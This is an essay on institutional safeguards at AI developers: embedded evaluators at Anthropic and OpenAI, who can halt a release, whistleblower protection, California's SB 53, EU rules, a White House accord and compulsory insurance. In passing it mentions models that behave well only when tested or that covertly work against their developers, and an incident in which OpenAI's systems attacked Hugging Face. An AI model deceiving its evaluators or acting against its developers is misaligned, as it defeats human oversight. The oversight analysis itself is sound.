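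Inspectors with a checklist could probably catch some failures at AI developers. They would have had a good chance of finding that DeepSeek had left a database accessible without a password, or that supervisors at Uber's driverless-car unit rarely checked the videos of their operators. A checklist is much less useful for discovering whether a model behaves well only when it is being tested.

### Outside attention

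Mining offers good evidence that publicity can improve safety. Since 2010, American law has required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although these records were already public. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that injuries at these companies' mines fell by 13% and safety citations by 11%, relative to mines whose owners didn't have to file such reports. Output per worker also fell, by about 0.9%. Showing investors the records seems to have made managers act on them.

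*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found a similar link between analyst coverage and fewer injuries. This evidence is weaker because analysts choose which companies to follow and may prefer well-run ones.

Anthropic's listing has already brought some of its security incidents to investors' attention. Mines and factories count their injuries under common rules, but AI developers have no comparable record. An analyst who wants to know whether Anthropic became safer last quarter can read about incidents it chose or had to disclose, but can't compare their number with Google's. The analyst's profit forecast, however, is easy to check. Without common measures of safety, more attention from investors could increase the pressure to meet that forecast more than the pressure to be careful.

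### Spare money

A company with spare money can afford to wait, as Anthropic did in 2026. Small and midsize airlines had fewer accidents after profitable years. OpenAI's safety team, by contrast, had to compete with customers for chips.

Managers can always find another use for money or chips, so a company needs a rule that reserves some for safety. The rule also has to allow for growth. Suppose again that a company starts with 100 units of computing power and doubles its supply every year. If it promises its safety team 20 units a year, the team gets 80 units over four years. If it promises 5% of its supply, the team gets 5, 10, 20 and 40 units, or 75 in total. The 5% promise sounds much smaller, but it provides nearly as much overall and twice as much in the fourth year, when the models are most capable.

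The evidence on spare money concerns profits at airlines that regulators already watched closely. It doesn't show that a rich company will be careful, and Cruise had safety problems despite billions of dollars in backing from General Motors.

### Evaluators whom companies choose

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measured pollution from factories. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

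AI developers use a system closer to Gujarat's old one. Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators and negotiate separate terms with each. Money is less of a problem than it was there, because some evaluators refuse payment. But evaluators may still worry about losing access if they criticize a developer too harshly.

Evaluators, usually from outside the company, used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A developer's staff may use a model for months before the public can, and it could do serious damage inside the company during that time. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn from the model alone. Apollo argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the incident in which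 OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing is sound.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six received company equipment and office space. They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's risk assessment teams do.

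According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on making models behave as intended. It withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR keeps the team separate from its other staff so that Anthropic's secrets don't reach people who work with competitors.

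METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information and has the final say on what belongs in those categories. METR can tell readers what access it had. A dishonest company could abuse this final say, but it would know that METR could warn the public.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, but on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

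| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, for comparison | Assess risks, incidents and safeguards | Six staff with access similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic can't veto it but can redact set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with selected models and records | Two reports, with possible redactions |
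| Transluce at OpenAI | Check whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, covering released models only |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in one very large training run | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | METR's findings, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Researchers working with OpenAI's staff | Some findings, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

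Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, and it hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The rules on talking to employees are especially restrictive. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious concern about a manager is unlikely to accept that condition. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to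 employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow Apollo to disclose any refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly essential to the deal. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program breaks Altman's pledge.

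Giving an evaluator access helps only if its findings reach someone who can act on them. One notable strength of OpenAI's program is that Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to halt a release.

### What evaluators have found so far

METR's critical reviews of Anthropic suggest that it doesn't simply approve whatever the company writes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise its report in response.

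In October METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models behaving badly had been low in July. As 春夏冬 describes the review, METR attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to do such damage, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading private material, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public report suggested.

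METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. A second opinion is most useful on such questions, because developers have a reason not to declare that their models have crossed a threshold.

However, METR published its second opinion 113 days after the date it assessed. A public review that late seems unlikely to stop a dangerous model that the company's staff are already using.

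Redactions also limit what readers can learn. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher factor plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was accurate but more reassuring than the full evidence. METR wrote that Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

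These reviews don't test Anthropic's new arrangement because they were done under older terms, which gave the company broader powers. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review but didn't. METR notes that the company could redact any non-public information from the November reports. The first real test of the new terms will come if METR wants to publish a finding that could delay an important release.

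Older companies have given evaluators access too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google and Meta, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But all these arrangements are voluntary, and evaluators can't stop a release. Evaluators have shown that they can find mistakes, but nobody has yet shown that developers who give them access have fewer accidents.

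### Who can stop a release

The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board. The engineers had the right information and reached the right people in time, but they lacked the authority to stop the launch.

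After NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, investigators recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Similarly, EU law requires a named "qualified person" to certify each batch of a drug before the manufacturer can sell it. Both arrangements take the decision away from whoever benefits most from going ahead. But the argument for them comes mainly from studying disasters, and investigators rarely examine launches that a cautious person stopped unnecessarily.

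A useful question about an AI developer is who can stop a release and who can overrule that person. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The Foundation's safety committee could still intervene from above if it learned of the danger in time and was willing to oppose the executives.

Google DeepMind has not made clear who could halt a release against the executives' wishes. The Future of Life Institute recommends a clear chain of authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. xAI's arrangement is even weaker, because the institute found no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

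Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer who oversees its safety framework. As of November 2026, the officer was co-founder Sam McCandlish. A founder has the standing to challenge Dario Amodei, which a newly hired manager might lack. But McCandlish also belongs to the group whose special share carries most of the shareholder votes, so he isn't independent of the people he is supposed to check.

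Members of committees with formal authority can still back down or lose their positions, as the OpenAI directors who fired Altman did. Automatic rules, such as the pause built into OpenAI's new monitoring tools, may be more durable. Executives can presumably change such a rule, but they would have to do so deliberately, and some employees would notice.

### Staff who report problems

Employees often know about a danger before the people with the power to stop it do. Many people at Cruise, for example, knew what its car had done before the company met regulators. A reporting channel lets staff pass on such information, and whistleblower protection bars the company from punishing them for it.

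Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied internal reporting systems at American companies. Companies whose employees used these systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. A large number of reports can therefore be a good sign, because it suggests that staff trust the system. But the study measured lawsuits rather than accidents, and well-managed companies may have both more reports and fewer problems.

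Aviation goes further by rewarding people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. An AI developer could do the same for an engineer who discovers a faulty test. Many safety specialists admire the aviation system, but nobody has run a controlled test of how many crashes it prevents.

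OpenAI's record shows how a company can discourage reports without banning them. Until May 2024, it threatened in its exit paperwork to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing employee, refused to sign. OpenAI's internal process failed to protect employees, and the company dropped the terms and Altman apologized only after journalists revealed them.

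Older companies have similar problems. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticizing the company. The institute also found no clear whistleblowing policy at Alibaba, founded in 1999, or at Z.ai and DeepSeek, both at least 20 years younger.

California law now adds some protection for employees who report dangers. A frontier developer may not punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for telling state or federal authorities that they reasonably believe its activities pose a catastrophic danger. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the person informed about what happens to the report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. However, an engineer who works on an ordinary product and discovers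 a danger may not be protected, because they may not count as responsible for managing such risks.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

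SB 53 legally requires a company to keep its own promises but lets the company decide what to promise. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking the law. A start-up with little revenue doesn't have to publish a framework even if its model is highly capable, so the law is most lenient toward the kind of company that research on new ventures suggests most needs watching.

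Only California's attorney general can seek penalties for these violations, up to $1 million each. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90 million a day, or $1 million every 16 minutes, so the publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

The EU's rules are stricter. They presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", whatever its developer's revenue. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so whether a company signed was unrelated to its age.

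The European Commission enforces these rules and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be nearly $1 billion if its revenue in the second half of 2026 only matched the first half. Even a fine that large might not make a developer wait, because a one-month delay could reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 12% at its recent growth rate. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which would be a much greater threat.

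Mistral, the EU's leading developer, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could impose fines, so the ranking doesn't prove that the rules have failed. A developer can also give its safety framework to the Commission without publishing the whole document, so European regulators may know more about Mistral than the institute did. Both laws are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent accidents.

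### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

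The accord covers both old and young companies, including xAI through its owner, SpaceX. But it gives no agency the power to punish companies that don't comply. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception, but that remedy would be slow and uncertain.

The word "auditor" is also vague. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, although their access falls well short of what Altman had promised. A company could meet the deadline with a six-week visit by people it selected. The Gujarat trial showed that it matters a great deal who chooses auditors and who checks their work. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

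### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive that a judgment-proof company lacks. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 billion declines a $30 million safety measure that would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm by half a percentage point.

Suppose the law requires this company to carry insurance for the full $10 billion, and the insurer can see which safety measures the company takes. The measure reduces the insurer's expected losses by $50 million. If the insurer cuts the premium by that much, the company gains $20 million by adopting the measure.

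The arrangement can fail in two ways:

- The required cover may be too small. If the law demands only $3 billion, the insurer and the company together stand to lose $4 billion. The measure then saves them $20 million, which is less than it costs.
- The insurer may be unable to see how careful the company is. The premium then stays the same whatever the company does, and the insurer pays for any disaster. The company saves nothing by adopting the measure, so its incentive is even weaker than it was without insurance.

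Insurance therefore depends on inspection, and American nuclear power combines the two. Operators must buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. They also inspect one another's plants through an industry body they created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and their mutual insurer uses that body's ratings to set premiums.

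Insurance requirements can weaken when lawmakers don't update them. Most American trucking companies that carry ordinary freight between states need only $750,000 of liability cover, an amount that hasn't changed since the 1980s, though prices have roughly tripled. The evidence from workplace insurance is more encouraging. High premiums were associated with fewer injuries among companies that had just met their profit forecasts.

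Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI rules require developers to carry such insurance. A law could instead require companies developing frontier models to have enough assets to pay for the harm they might do. That would exclude many start-ups, including careful ones, and leave frontier development to companies as rich as Google and Anthropic.

Both remedies work best for harms of perhaps a few billion dollars. No insurer or AI developer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. A government could charge each developer a fee based on the risk it creates, but it would need a good estimate of that risk, and METR and Anthropic still disagree about whether a model crossed a threshold months ago. For harms that large, regulators would have to require safety measures directly and have the power to stop a release until the measures were in place.
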